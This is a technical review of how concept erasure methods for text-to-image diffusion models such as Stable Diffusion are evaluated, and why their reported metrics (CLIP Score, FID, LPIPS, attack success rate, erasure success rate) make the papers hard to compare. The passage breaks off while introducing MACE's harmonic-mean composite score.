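# Why results from concept erasure studies are hard to compare

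## What concept erasure is and how a study scores it

Concept erasure means changing a text-to-image model, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character, a kind of object, or nudity. Many papers call it concept unlearning. The concept to remove is the *target concept*. The model before the change is the *base model*, and the model after it is the *edited model*. The base model is most often version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly released weights. Research began growing quickly in 2023, and researchers have developed new methods much faster than they have agreed on how to test them.

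Concept erasure differs from machine unlearning in the strict sense. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes unlearning as removing the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Nobody can list the training pictures from which a model learned Van Gogh's brushwork, so concept erasure targets the concept itself.

### From a prompt to an image

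*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to place an image and its caption close together in one numerical space. A denoising network, the U-Net, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, usually over tens of steps, guided by the text vectors. It works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels. The starting noise comes from a random seed, so the same prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture. Researchers can therefore compare pictures from before and after erasure in matched pairs.

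The words act on the picture in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Two weight matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, multiply each text vector $c$ to give a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$. Each patch of the half-formed picture has a query $q$, and the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. A patch whose query matches the key for "cypress" takes in mostly the value for "cypress". Many erasure methods edit these two matrices, because they are where a name gets its visual meaning.

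A further mechanism, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the hold of the prompt. At each step $t$ the network predicts the noise in the current picture $z_t$ twice, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

The guidance scale $\alpha$ is often 7.5. Reversing the sign of the second term steers a picture away from a prompt, and several erasure methods build on this.

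### Why developers want to remove concepts

Early work on concept erasure was motivated by worries about copyright and nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) includes a user study in which thirteen participants rated how confident they were that a picture came from a given artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21 out of 5, slightly more than real work by similar human artists (3.16). On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts.

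Safety filters and retraining both work poorly for a model that anyone can download. A user with the code can switch off a filter in seconds. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours and still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the same prompts. Erasure is much faster. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method takes about five minutes per concept.

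### Three families of methods

Fine-tuning methods train the base model a little further on a new objective. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the base model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains the edited weights $\theta$ until the prediction for the target's name $c$ matches a negatively guided one:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big)$$

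Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u changes the other weights and has a more global effect, which suits erasing nudity better than erasing a painter's style. CA, the method of Kumari and colleagues, instead replaces the target with a broader concept, called an "anchor". After training, the model's prediction for a Van Gogh painting is roughly what the base model would predict for a plain painting.

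Closed-form methods skip the training loop and calculate new weights in one go. The standard example is UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. The user lists the concepts to erase, $E$, each with a replacement $c_i^*$ (an artist's name might become "art"), and the concepts to preserve, $P$. The method then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

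$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, so the answer is a formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later method in the same family, gives UCE's objective with an extra term that guarantees the inverse exists.

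The remaining family of methods intervenes while the model generates an image, without changing the weights. SLD, the best-known example, alters the guidance at each denoising step to steer the image away from unsafe content. Other methods edit the text vectors or rewrite the prompt. The drawback is that whoever runs the model can skip the intervention.

Eleven methods come up again and again in the comparisons.

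| Method | Family | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) | fine-tuning | trains the model away from its own prediction for the target |
| CA, also AC (Concept Ablation) | fine-tuning | replaces the target with a broader anchor concept |
| FMN (Forget-Me-Not) | fine-tuning | weakens the cross-attention that the target's words receive |
| SDD (safe self-distillation) | fine-tuning | makes the prediction for the target match the one for an empty prompt |
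| SalUn (saliency unlearning) | fine-tuning | updates only the weights that matter most for the target |
| SPM (Semi-Permeable Membrane) | fine-tuning, with an adapter | trains a tiny add-on module that can move to other models |
| Receler | fine-tuning, with an adapter | trains a small eraser in the cross-attention layers against adversarial prompts |
| UCE (Unified Concept Editing) | closed-form | solves for new cross-attention matrices, for many concepts at once |
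| MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) | closed-form, with adapters | trains one adapter per concept and merges up to 100 of them |
| RECE (Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure) | closed-form | finds text vectors that still bring the target back and erases those too |
| SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) | during generation | steers each denoising step away from unsafe content |

Papers apply the family labels inconsistently. Kim and Qi class FMN as fine-tuning, while Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, class it as closed-form editing. MACE is a hybrid of the two. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as an extension of UCE that needs separate training for each concept before the closed-form merge.

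### What a study wants to know

A test of any of these methods checks whether the target is gone, whether everything else is intact, and whether the erasure holds when the prompts vary. An *erasure measure* scores how completely the method removed the target, and a *retention measure* scores how well the edited model still produces everything else.

There is a tradeoff between erasing a concept and preserving the model's other abilities, as tests of ESD at different strengths show. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found that $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of nudity cases and cut classification accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. These figures rose to 88% and 14% at $\eta = 3$, and to 92% and 34% at $\eta = 10$. The strongest setting scores best on erasure alone, but it harms pictures of ordinary objects so much that few people would want to use the model.

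Varied prompts are a separate problem because many different prompts can produce the same concept. An *explicit prompt* names the target, while an *implicit prompt* describes or suggests it without the name. Other prompts misspell the name, and an attacker can optimise an adversarial prompt until the model produces the target again. Early claims differed on whether a user could recover an erased concept. The ESD paper presented its erasure as impossible to circumvent, even for a user with access to the weights. Kumari and colleagues wrote that such a user could train the concept back in, and that a clever enough prompt might also recover it. Kim and Qi list nine attacks that use prompts, text vectors or the model's internal representations, which supports Kumari and colleagues' more cautious view.

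### The common measures

*Classifier accuracy* compares each image with a label. The tester generates $N$ images $x_i$ from prompts for the target $c$, runs a pretrained classifier $f$ on them, and reports the share that it assigns to the target:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=c\big)$$

For the ESD paper, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time and generated 500 images of each class. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. The same formula also measures retention when applied to the nine classes meant to be kept, where average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. A low score after erasure means less for "cassette player", on which the base model scored only 15.6% before erasure, than for "French horn", which began at 99.6%.

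Kim and Qi call the share of images in which the target *remains* the "Erasure Success Rate", even though a lower score is better. Fuchi and Takagi list a measure with the same initials, ESR-k, for which a higher score is better because it is the share of images in which the target is *absent* from the classifier's top $k$ predictions.

*Attack success rate* (ASR) uses the first of those counts on harder prompts $y_i^{\text{adv}}$, often adversarial ones:

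$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\text{the detector finds } c \text{ in the image from } y_i^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The detector is the classifier or vision-language model that decides whether a concept is present. It usually needs a confidence threshold, which researchers must also choose.

*CLIP Score* compares an image with a text. CLIP turns both into vectors, $E_I(x)$ and $E_T(y)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, times a constant:

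$$\text{CLIP Score}(x,y) = w\cdot\max\big(\cos(E_I(x),E_T(y)),\,0\big)$$

A CLIP score is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a text's embedding, multiplied by a constant $w$. A lower score against the text "Van Gogh style" suggests better erasure, while a higher score against the captions of everyday photographs in the MS-COCO dataset suggests better retention. The original definition sets $w$ at 2.5, but many papers use 100 or 1, so a mean cosine of 0.25 can appear in print as 0.625, 25 or 0.25. Rescaling does not always make scores agree. For unedited Stable Diffusion on COCO captions, the UCE paper reports 31.32 and the ESD paper reports 0.1592, which still differ after moving the decimal point. A related measure, CLIP accuracy, is the share of images that lie closer to the target's text than to the anchor's.

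*FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a feature vector, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike, but studies differ in what they compare the edited model's images with. Some use real COCO photographs, so a low FID means that the pictures are realistic. Others use the base model's images, in which case a low FID means that little has changed.

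*KID* and *CMMD* also compare two sets, through a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It asks whether images from the same set resemble each other more than they resemble images from the other set:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are feature vectors from one set, $b$ and $b'$ are from the other, and $k$ is a similarity function. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) uses Inception features of length $d$ with $k(a,b) = (a^{\top}b/d+1)^3$, and can be used with a few hundred images. CMMD uses CLIP features with $k(a,b)=\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed width.

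*LPIPS* (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares one image with one other, normally the edited model's picture $x$ with the base model's picture $x_0$ for the same prompt and seed. It adds up the weighted differences between the two pictures' features $\phi^l$ at several layers $l$ of a vision network:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi^l_{hw}(x)-\phi^l_{hw}(x_0)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

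$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer, and $w_l$ holds learned weights. A higher LPIPS means a bigger difference, despite the word "similarity" in the name. Testers want LPIPS high for the erased style and low for everything else.

Since these measures compare different things, they can give conflicting results for the same model and all be correct. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used UCE to erase 50 artists at once, the CLIP Score on COCO captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.22, while LPIPS reached 0.22, compared with 0.05 for a single artist. The pictures still matched their captions but differed from the ones the model made before the erasure. Whether that counts as damage depends on what the user wanted to keep.

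### One score from start to finish: erasing "Van Gogh style"

Kumari and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow a single score through all the choices behind it. They first chose to erase the styles of four painters, including Van Gogh, with generic painting as the anchor. What counts as "Van Gogh style" is a matter of judgment. After the erasure, their model could still paint *The Starry Night* from its title. They treated the painting as a separate concept to erase, but a stricter tester could call the same result a failure.

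The researchers then wrote ten prompts for Van Gogh by captioning real paintings with the help of software. All ten contain his name, and seven ask for trees or wheat fields. Fuchi and Takagi show how much the choice of prompts affects the results. They tested eleven methods on Van Gogh and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher being better. On prompts that named him, every method scored between 0.94 and 0.98. On implicit prompts, such as one for a lone oak under a swirling starry night, seven of the eleven scored zero. SDD did best there, at 0.58, but it had also lost about 70% of the base model's CLIP Score on ordinary captions, and a model that can no longer draw most things will avoid Van Gogh's style for that reason alone.

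Researchers also choose a base model and how to run it. Kumari and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps of the DDPM sampler, where a sampler is the rule for removing noise at each step. They generated 200 images per concept, 20 per prompt.

This study used CLIP to judge whether those 200 images still looked like Van Gogh's work. The CLIP Score compares each image with the text "Van Gogh style", and CLIP accuracy depends on whether CLIP matches the image to the target or the anchor. The ESD paper (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues) used no detector for its figures on painters. It reported LPIPS, which was 0.35 between edited and unedited pictures in Van Gogh's style and 0.23 for other styles after the same edit. These figures show that the Van Gogh pictures changed more than the rest, but not that the style is gone, since a picture could change a lot and remain recognisably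 his.

Researchers also choose the reference set, the images against which they compare the edited model's output. For KID, Kumari and colleagues used the base model's images, and wanted a high value for Van Gogh, whose style they had erased, and a low one for related painters. For FID, they used 30,000 real COCO photographs.

The last step is to combine the scores into a summary number. The main plots in their paper show averages over the four painters, not results for Van Gogh alone. Such averages can hide large differences between painters. In the tests by Fuchi and Takagi, ESD's mean score for painters on implicit prompts was 0.178, but its scores were zero for Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai and 0.714 for Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator. With a different fourth painter, the mean could have been as low as zero or higher than 0.178.

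The published FIDs for ESD and CA are a poor guide to which method does less harm to a model's general image quality, because the two papers report different scores for the unedited model. ESD-u has an FID of 13.68 and CA has 16.99 (lower is better), but the unedited model scored 14.50 in the ESD paper and 16.35 in the CA paper. That baseline difference of 1.85 is more than half of the 3.31 gap between the methods, and nearly three times the 0.64 that CA's erasure added to its own baseline. The erasure targets also differ, since the ESD-u figure comes from a model with nudity erased and the CA figure is a mean over all of that paper's edited models.

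Scores can rank two methods only if every other choice is the same: the concept, the prompts, the base model and its settings, the number of images, the detector, the reference set and the way of averaging. If any of these differs, the gap between the scores combines the effects of the method and of that choice, and a reader can't separate them from the scores alone.

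## Which metrics the studies report

A reader can compare two erasure methods from their papers only if both papers report the same metric. In an appendix to the paper on their own evaluation method, EraseEval, Fuchi and Takagi listed the metrics used in 20 papers that propose concept erasure methods.

### Twenty papers and their metrics

The table below regroups that list by metric to show the overlaps. Nine of the 20 methods, such as ESD and UCE, appeared earlier. The other 11, such as EAP and SAeUron, are included only for their choice of metrics.

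| Metric | Papers (of 20) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Score | 17 | all except FMN, SalUn and SAeUron |
| FID | 14 | ESD, UCE, SPM, MACE, RECE, SDD, SalUn, KPOP, EMCID, ConceptPrune, Few-shot Erasing, DoCo, SAeUron, Adaptive Guided Erasure |
| LPIPS | 7 | ESD, UCE, RECE, SDD, EAP, KPOP, EMCID |
| Classifier accuracy | 4 | ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune, Few-shot Erasing |
| ESR and PSR (erasing and preserving success rates) | 3 | EAP, KPOP, Adaptive Guided Erasure |
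| Unlearning accuracy | 2 | SalUn, SAeUron |
| CLIP accuracy | 2 | CA, DoCo |
| ASR | 2 | RECE, ConceptPrune |
| Entries that occur once | 1 each | KID (CA), CLIP error rate (SPM), ConceptBench (FMN), ICEB (EMCID), detection rate (RECE), CLIP similarity (ConceptPrune), erasure score (a method by Pham and colleagues), two accuracies on other concepts (SAeUron), MACE's own metrics |

Each paper has one to five entries, about three on average. Only two pairs of papers have identical lists: ESD and UCE, and DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit. The papers in each pair share a first author, as do the three papers that report ESR and PSR. Researchers seem to reuse their own metrics more readily than they adopt other people's.

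Of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty papers, 29 have no metric name in common. FMN accounts for 19 of them because it reports only ConceptBench, a test that its developers published together with the method. Another pair is SalUn, which reports FID and unlearning accuracy, and EAP, which reports ESR, PSR, CLIP Score and LPIPS. The other nine also pair SalUn or SAeUron with a paper that does not report FID.

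The inventory omits at least one result, the FID that Kumari and colleagues measured for CA against COCO photographs. With that entry added, CA shares a metric with SalUn and SAeUron, and the number of pairs with no shared metric falls to 27. Judging by metric names alone, about 86% of the pairs overlap, which looks like a decent basis for comparison.

### One name for several quantities

Most of that overlap disappears when Fuchi and Takagi break the names down into what the researchers computed. Under the name FID, eight papers compare the edited model's images with COCO photographs, four compare them with the base model's own images, and one compares them with UnlearnCanvas, a dataset of stylised pictures for testing unlearning. (These add up to 13, one fewer than the 14 papers with an entry for FID.)

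Papers also use CLIP Score in different ways. Six papers check retention by computing it on COCO captions, and five do so by using the base model's output as the reference. Eight papers use it to check erasure, by comparing the edited model's images with a text. Fuchi and Takagi call this last use "CLIP Similarity", but their list by paper uses that name only for ConceptPrune.

No quantity in the breakdown appears in more than eight papers. Eight papers make 28 pairs, so any one quantity allows a comparison in at most 28 of the 190 pairs of papers, or 15%.

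The two main kinds of FID use different reference images, so comparing their scores can mislead. Against COCO photographs, the unedited model scored 14.50 in the ESD paper. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, used the unedited model's images as the reference, so the unedited model scores exactly zero. After they erased 100 celebrities, their edited model scored 12.3 on other celebrities it was meant to keep. That score measures how far the edited model's images have moved from the unedited model's, so it doesn't show an improvement on the unedited model, even though it is lower than 14.50.

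Wu and colleagues also measured FID on pictures of the erased celebrities, where they wanted a high score. RECE had the highest, at 568.3. But its FID was similarly high, at 573.1, on the celebrities it should have kept, and its sample pictures were just black or noise.

Whether a higher CLIP Score is better also depends on the prompts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for each erased painter. The model with Van Gogh erased scored 21.08 on prompts for his style, where lower is better, and 26.52 on COCO captions, where higher is better.

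The "erasure success rate" is more confusing still. As noted earlier, Kim and Qi count the images that still show the target, while ESR-k counts those without it in the classifier's top $k$ guesses. Suppose a tester generates 100 images after an erasure. The target is the classifier's top guess for 10 of them and is among its top five guesses for 30. The same images then give three different scores:

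- 10% under Kim and Qi's definition, where lower is better
- 90% under ESR-1, where higher is better
- 70% under ESR-5, where higher is better

The companion measure, PSR-k, is the share of images of other concepts in which the right concept is among the top $k$ guesses. A larger $k$ makes retention look better and erasure look worse for the same model. Kim and Qi also suggest computing their own ESR on prompts unrelated to the target to measure what the model has kept. If the tester then counts the concept that each prompt asks for, a higher ESR is better in this use and worse in the other, within the same survey.

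Studies also sometimes use different names for the same quantity. The ESD paper calls the share of images in which a detector finds the target "classifier accuracy", Sun and colleagues call it $\text{Acc}_e$, and *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls it "target proportion". *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) instead reports the share of images without the target, as "erasing ability".

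Attack success rate has one formula, but its value depends heavily on the prompts. Sun and colleagues ran the unedited model on three sets of prompts and measured the share of images with sexual content. The rate was 0.52 on I2P, which contains real users' prompts and no deliberate attacks. It was 0.63 on MMA-Diffusion and 0.98 on Ring-A-Bell, which both contain adversarial prompts.

### What the papers test

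Metric names do not show which concepts and abilities the researchers tested. Two of the benchmark papers include tables that list them. The table by Wei and colleagues covers nine method papers. All nine tested erasure with prompts that name the target, and eight measured image quality. Six checked a selection of other concepts that the model should keep, and three used implicit prompts. Only the UCE paper looked at gender and ethnic bias. The table marks none of the nine as testing concepts that closely resemble the target.

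Moon and colleagues cover six method papers. All six measured how often the target still appears, and five measured general image quality and how well pictures match ordinary captions. Only MACE checked concepts closely related to the target, and only Receler tested adversarial prompts. None tried prompts in other languages.

Each table puts its own paper's benchmark in the last row, the only row with a tick in every column. The columns reflect what each benchmark offers. Wei and colleagues have no column for adversarial attacks, and Moon and colleagues have none for social bias. Still, both tables show that nearly every method paper tries to measure whether the target has gone and whether the model's pictures are still good. The papers are hard to compare mainly because they measure these two things differently.

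Four methods appear in both tables, and the tables agree about the concepts tested for only one of them.

| Method | Concepts tested, according to Wei and colleagues | Concepts tested, according to Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CA | objects, copyrighted content | objects, copyrighted content, styles, celebrities, unsafe content |
| ESD | objects, styles, unsafe content | objects, styles, celebrities, unsafe content |
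| UCE | objects, styles, unsafe content | objects, styles, celebrities, unsafe content |
| MACE | objects, styles, celebrities, unsafe content | objects, styles, celebrities, unsafe content |

Moon and colleagues are right that the CA paper tested styles, because Kumari and colleagues erased the styles of four painters. Wei and colleagues count four copyright concepts for CA, so they may have put the painters in that category. For ESD, both tables include objects, styles and nudity, which match the experiments described earlier, but they disagree about celebrities.

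Wei and colleagues also wrongly give CA no tick for testing concepts that the model should keep, since Kumari and colleagues measured KID on related painters for this purpose. Moon and colleagues give CA no tick for testing close relatives of the target either.

The tables also differ on MACE, probably because they define "similar" concepts differently. Moon and colleagues mark it as having been tested on close relatives of the target, since its developers tested other artists' styles. Wei and colleagues count other concepts from the same domain as a random selection, and reserve "similar" for the target's nearest neighbours. A method paper's own experiments are a more reliable guide to what it tested than a later paper's summary.

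### Why researchers choose different metrics

The metrics vary partly because researchers disagree about what erasure should achieve. For some purposes, it is enough that the target is absent, whatever replaces it. Fuchi and Takagi also want a request for a photo of Elon Musk, after he has been erased, to ideally produce a photo of someone else.

The usual erasure measures do not test whether the model produces a sensible image in place of the erased concept. If the concept is Elon Musk, a detector for his face gives the same result for a stranger's portrait and a grey square. When a lower CLIP Score counts as better erasure, the grey square can even score better, because a stranger's portrait still matches part of the prompt.

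Wu and colleagues wanted each erased celebrity to become a generic person. In their test, UCE scored better than their own method on both measures of erasure, but its sample pictures were black or noise. On prompts for the erased celebrities, UCE lowered the CLIP Score from the unedited model's 30.95 to 13.55, while their method lowered it to 21.54. Their detector, a vision-language model, still recognised 3.5% of the erased celebrities after their method and none after UCE. The damage is visible in the retention scores, where higher is better. UCE's CLIP Score was 14.10 on the celebrities it should have kept, against 31.59 for their method, and 13.15 on COCO captions, against 26.24.

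Researchers who care about the replacement therefore need a different test. Fuchi and Takagi compare captions of the pictures made before and after the erasure. Moon and colleagues measure what they call selective alignment, using 1,000 prompts for each target. A language model extracts every physical thing in the prompt except the target and writes a question about each one. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the picture. If the prompt puts Mickey Mouse on a bicycle, an ideal result has a bicycle and no Mickey Mouse. Moon and colleagues leave out nudity and other unsafe content because it tends to affect the whole scene.

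Researchers may agree that something sensible should replace the target but disagree on what it should be. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, point out that a model could replace Barack Obama with a person, an African American or a U.S. president, and they leave the choice to the user. A score for closeness to the replacement would depend on that choice.

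Some metrics also fit a method's design better than others. CLIP accuracy suits CA because CA already has an anchor to compare with the target. ESD has no anchor, so a tester would have to choose one before computing CLIP accuracy.

Studies also disagree on whether erasure must remove the target from the model or only stop the model from producing it. According to Chatthee and colleagues' summary, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that early guidance-based methods hide a concept instead of destroying it, and that an attacker can recover it. Its tests include having the model fill in part of an image and finish a partly denoised one. If the target reappears, the method has not removed it from the model.

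A researcher can use a detector and prompts that name the target to show that the model no longer responds to the name, but needs attacks or probes of the kind just described to show that the knowledge is gone. Only two of the 20 papers in the inventory report an attack success rate, so most of them cannot support the claim that the knowledge is gone. They may not have been intended to make that claim, though the ESD paper was.

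The choice of metric also depends on the kind of concept being erased. Testers can use face recognition for celebrities and a nudity detector for nudity, but a painter's style has no obvious detector. According to Fuchi and Takagi, researchers use LPIPS only for styles.

Studies may also report different metrics because some researchers choose tests that favor their own methods. Fuchi and Takagi note that the FMN and EMCID papers introduced their own tests, ConceptBench and ICEB, together with their methods, which leaves room for arbitrary choices. They do not show that either group chose a test for this reason, but readers can't easily rule this out when the same group designs both the method and the test.

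### Method papers from 2026

Three method papers from 2026 give little sign that the range of reported metrics has narrowed. They are too few to establish a trend, but they show that recent papers can still report very different metrics.

| | Chatthee and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target gone? | a different detector for each of celebrities, styles, nudity and copyrighted content | CLIP Score, FID and LPIPS, plus recognition accuracy (celebrities, objects and characters) or an aesthetic score (styles) | accuracy (objects, celebrities), CLIP Score (styles) |
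| Is the rest intact? | CMMD from the base model's images | CLIP Score, FID and LPIPS, plus accuracy or the aesthetic score | accuracy on kept concepts, CLIP Score, FID |
| Does it withstand attacks? | ASR under two attacks that search for prompts | no such measure among its stated metrics | ASR on three fixed sets of prompts |
| Combined score | none; curves of erasure against retention | none | harmonic mean of erasure and retention accuracy |

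All three papers use Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their main tests, erase celebrities and painters' styles, and compare their methods with ESD, CA and UCE. The papers by Chatthee and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues also use the same celebrity and nudity detectors.

The studies' other metrics differ. Chatthee and colleagues share no retention measure with Wu and colleagues. Chatthee and colleagues chose CMMD over FID because they consider it more stable and closer to human judgment. The choice is reasonable, but it means readers can't compare their retention scores with those of the other two papers.

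Researchers also change tests from earlier studies, sometimes for good reasons. Chatthee and colleagues based their evaluation on a study that had tested three celebrities, all white men, and one painter, Van Gogh. They expanded it to four painters and a more varied set of four celebrities. The new test is broader, but its averages are no longer comparable with the old ones.

Two papers can also use the same metric and still report conflicting results. Wu et al. and Sun et al. each erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then measured how often a detector recognised the erased celebrities and 100 others. Both ran UCE and ESD.

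| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised, Sun and colleagues | Other celebrities recognised, Sun and colleagues | Erased celebrities still recognised, Wu and colleagues | Other celebrities recognised, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ESD | 18.8% | 24.2% | 23.0% | 12.9% |

Sun and colleagues found that UCE was much better than ESD at keeping other celebrities and much worse at erasing the targets. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on both counts. Sun and colleagues erased all 100 celebrities together, while Wu and colleagues erased them one at a time, with each edit building on the last. By the hundredth edit, UCE's pictures had broken down and no detector could have recognised a face in them, so the groups' use of different detectors probably explains little of the reversal.

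## Metrics made for one study and scores that combine several measures

Researchers often define a new measure when the common ones miss something they care about. Several papers in the inventory by Fuchi and Takagi report a *one-off metric*, which only one study defines and uses. Others combine measures of erasure and retention into one number, a *composite score*. Both practices can make sense within a paper, but they make it harder to compare that paper with others.

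### Metrics that fill a gap

As the example of Elon Musk showed, an ordinary CLIP Score can rate a grey square as a better erasure than a portrait of a stranger. *Six-CD* (2024), a benchmark paper, introduced the *in-prompt CLIP Score* to test whether the harmless part of a prompt survives. Each test prompt has two versions: $y_i^{+}$ contains the unwanted concept, and $y_i^{-}$ leaves it out but is otherwise the same. The edited model $f_C$ draws $y_i^{+}$, and CLIP compares the picture with $y_i^{-}$:

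$$\text{in-prompt CLIP Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIP Score}\big(f_C(y_i^{+}),\,y_i^{-}\big)$$

A grey square scores badly on this metric because it matches none of the remaining text. But a model that has erased nothing can score well, since a picture of Mickey Mouse in a garden still matches a prompt about a garden, so the metric is only useful alongside a measure of erasure. No paper in the inventory lists it, though many came out before *Six-CD*. The three method papers from 2026 don't use it as a main metric.

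The *CLIP error rate* (CER) comes from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), the paper that introduced SPM. SPM replaces the target $c$ with a chosen surrogate $s$, and CER is the share of images that CLIP matches to the surrogate:

$$\text{CER}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\cos(E_I(x_i),E_T(s))>\cos(E_I(x_i),E_T(c))\big)$$

A higher CER means better erasure. If the surrogate is the same text as CA's anchor, then ignoring ties, CER equals 100% minus the CLIP accuracy that Kumari and colleagues had already used. Even so, the inventory lists CER only for SPM.

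CER can disagree with the CLIP Score. The SPM experiments compared CA with SA (Selective Amnesia), a fine-tuning method that borrows from continual learning. When Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were erased together, CA had the better (lower) CLIP Score on Mickey, at 56.14 against SA's 60.93. But SA did better on CER, as CLIP matched 51.12% of its pictures to the surrogate and only 14.00% of CA's. The CLIP Score measures how closely the pictures resemble the target on average, while CER depends only on which of two texts is closer, however small the margin.

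Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, wanted to measure the link between a name and its picture inside the model. They used textual inversion, a technique that searches for the text embedding that best reproduces a given set of pictures. For Elon Musk, they ran the search on the same photographs with the original model, which gave an embedding $e_o$, and with the edited model, which gave $e_f$. They then compared both with the embedding $e_r$ of his name:

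$$\text{memorization score}=\cos(e_r,e_o)\ \text{before erasure},\qquad \cos(e_r,e_f)\ \text{after}$$

The search has a random element, so they averaged five runs. Musk's score fell from 0.943 to 0.848, and they counted any fall as successful forgetting. The absolute values are hard to interpret, since "zebra" scored 0.899 after erasure, higher than the 0.877 "horse" scored before it. If the search finds an embedding that reproduces Musk's face, the edited model can still draw him, even if the score is low.

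The same paper introduced ConceptBench, a set of concepts for such tests. It covers identities (people, franchises, animal breeds and brands), objects and styles, with examples from LAION, a huge collection of web images and captions. According to Zhang and colleagues, existing benchmarks assessed general image quality, and none measured forgetting.

Researchers also needed a way to test edits to many concepts at once. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most early methods handled fewer than five concepts at a time. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMCID, which edits up to 1,000. A small test cannot show whether a method works at that scale, so the paper also introduced the ImageNet Concept Editing Benchmark (ICEB), which has two subtasks, uses free-form prompts and covers many concept categories. ICEB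 is a set of metrics, so it has no single formula.

In the inventory, neither benchmark appears outside the paper that introduced it.

### MACE's harmonic mean

Of the new metrics discussed here, the composite in the MACE paper has had the most influence. Lu and colleagues split the task into three parts. *Efficacy* means that the target's name no longer works, *generality* means that its synonyms no longer work either, and *specificity* means that other concepts survive. To test the erasure of an object class, they generated 200 images for the class name, 200 for each of three synonyms and 200 for each of nine other classes. CLIP classified the images, which gave accuracies $\text{Acc}_e$ for the erased name, $\text{Acc}_g$ for the synonyms and $\text{Acc}_s$ for the other classes. The composite is their harmonic mean, with the two erasure accuracies turned round so that higher is better:

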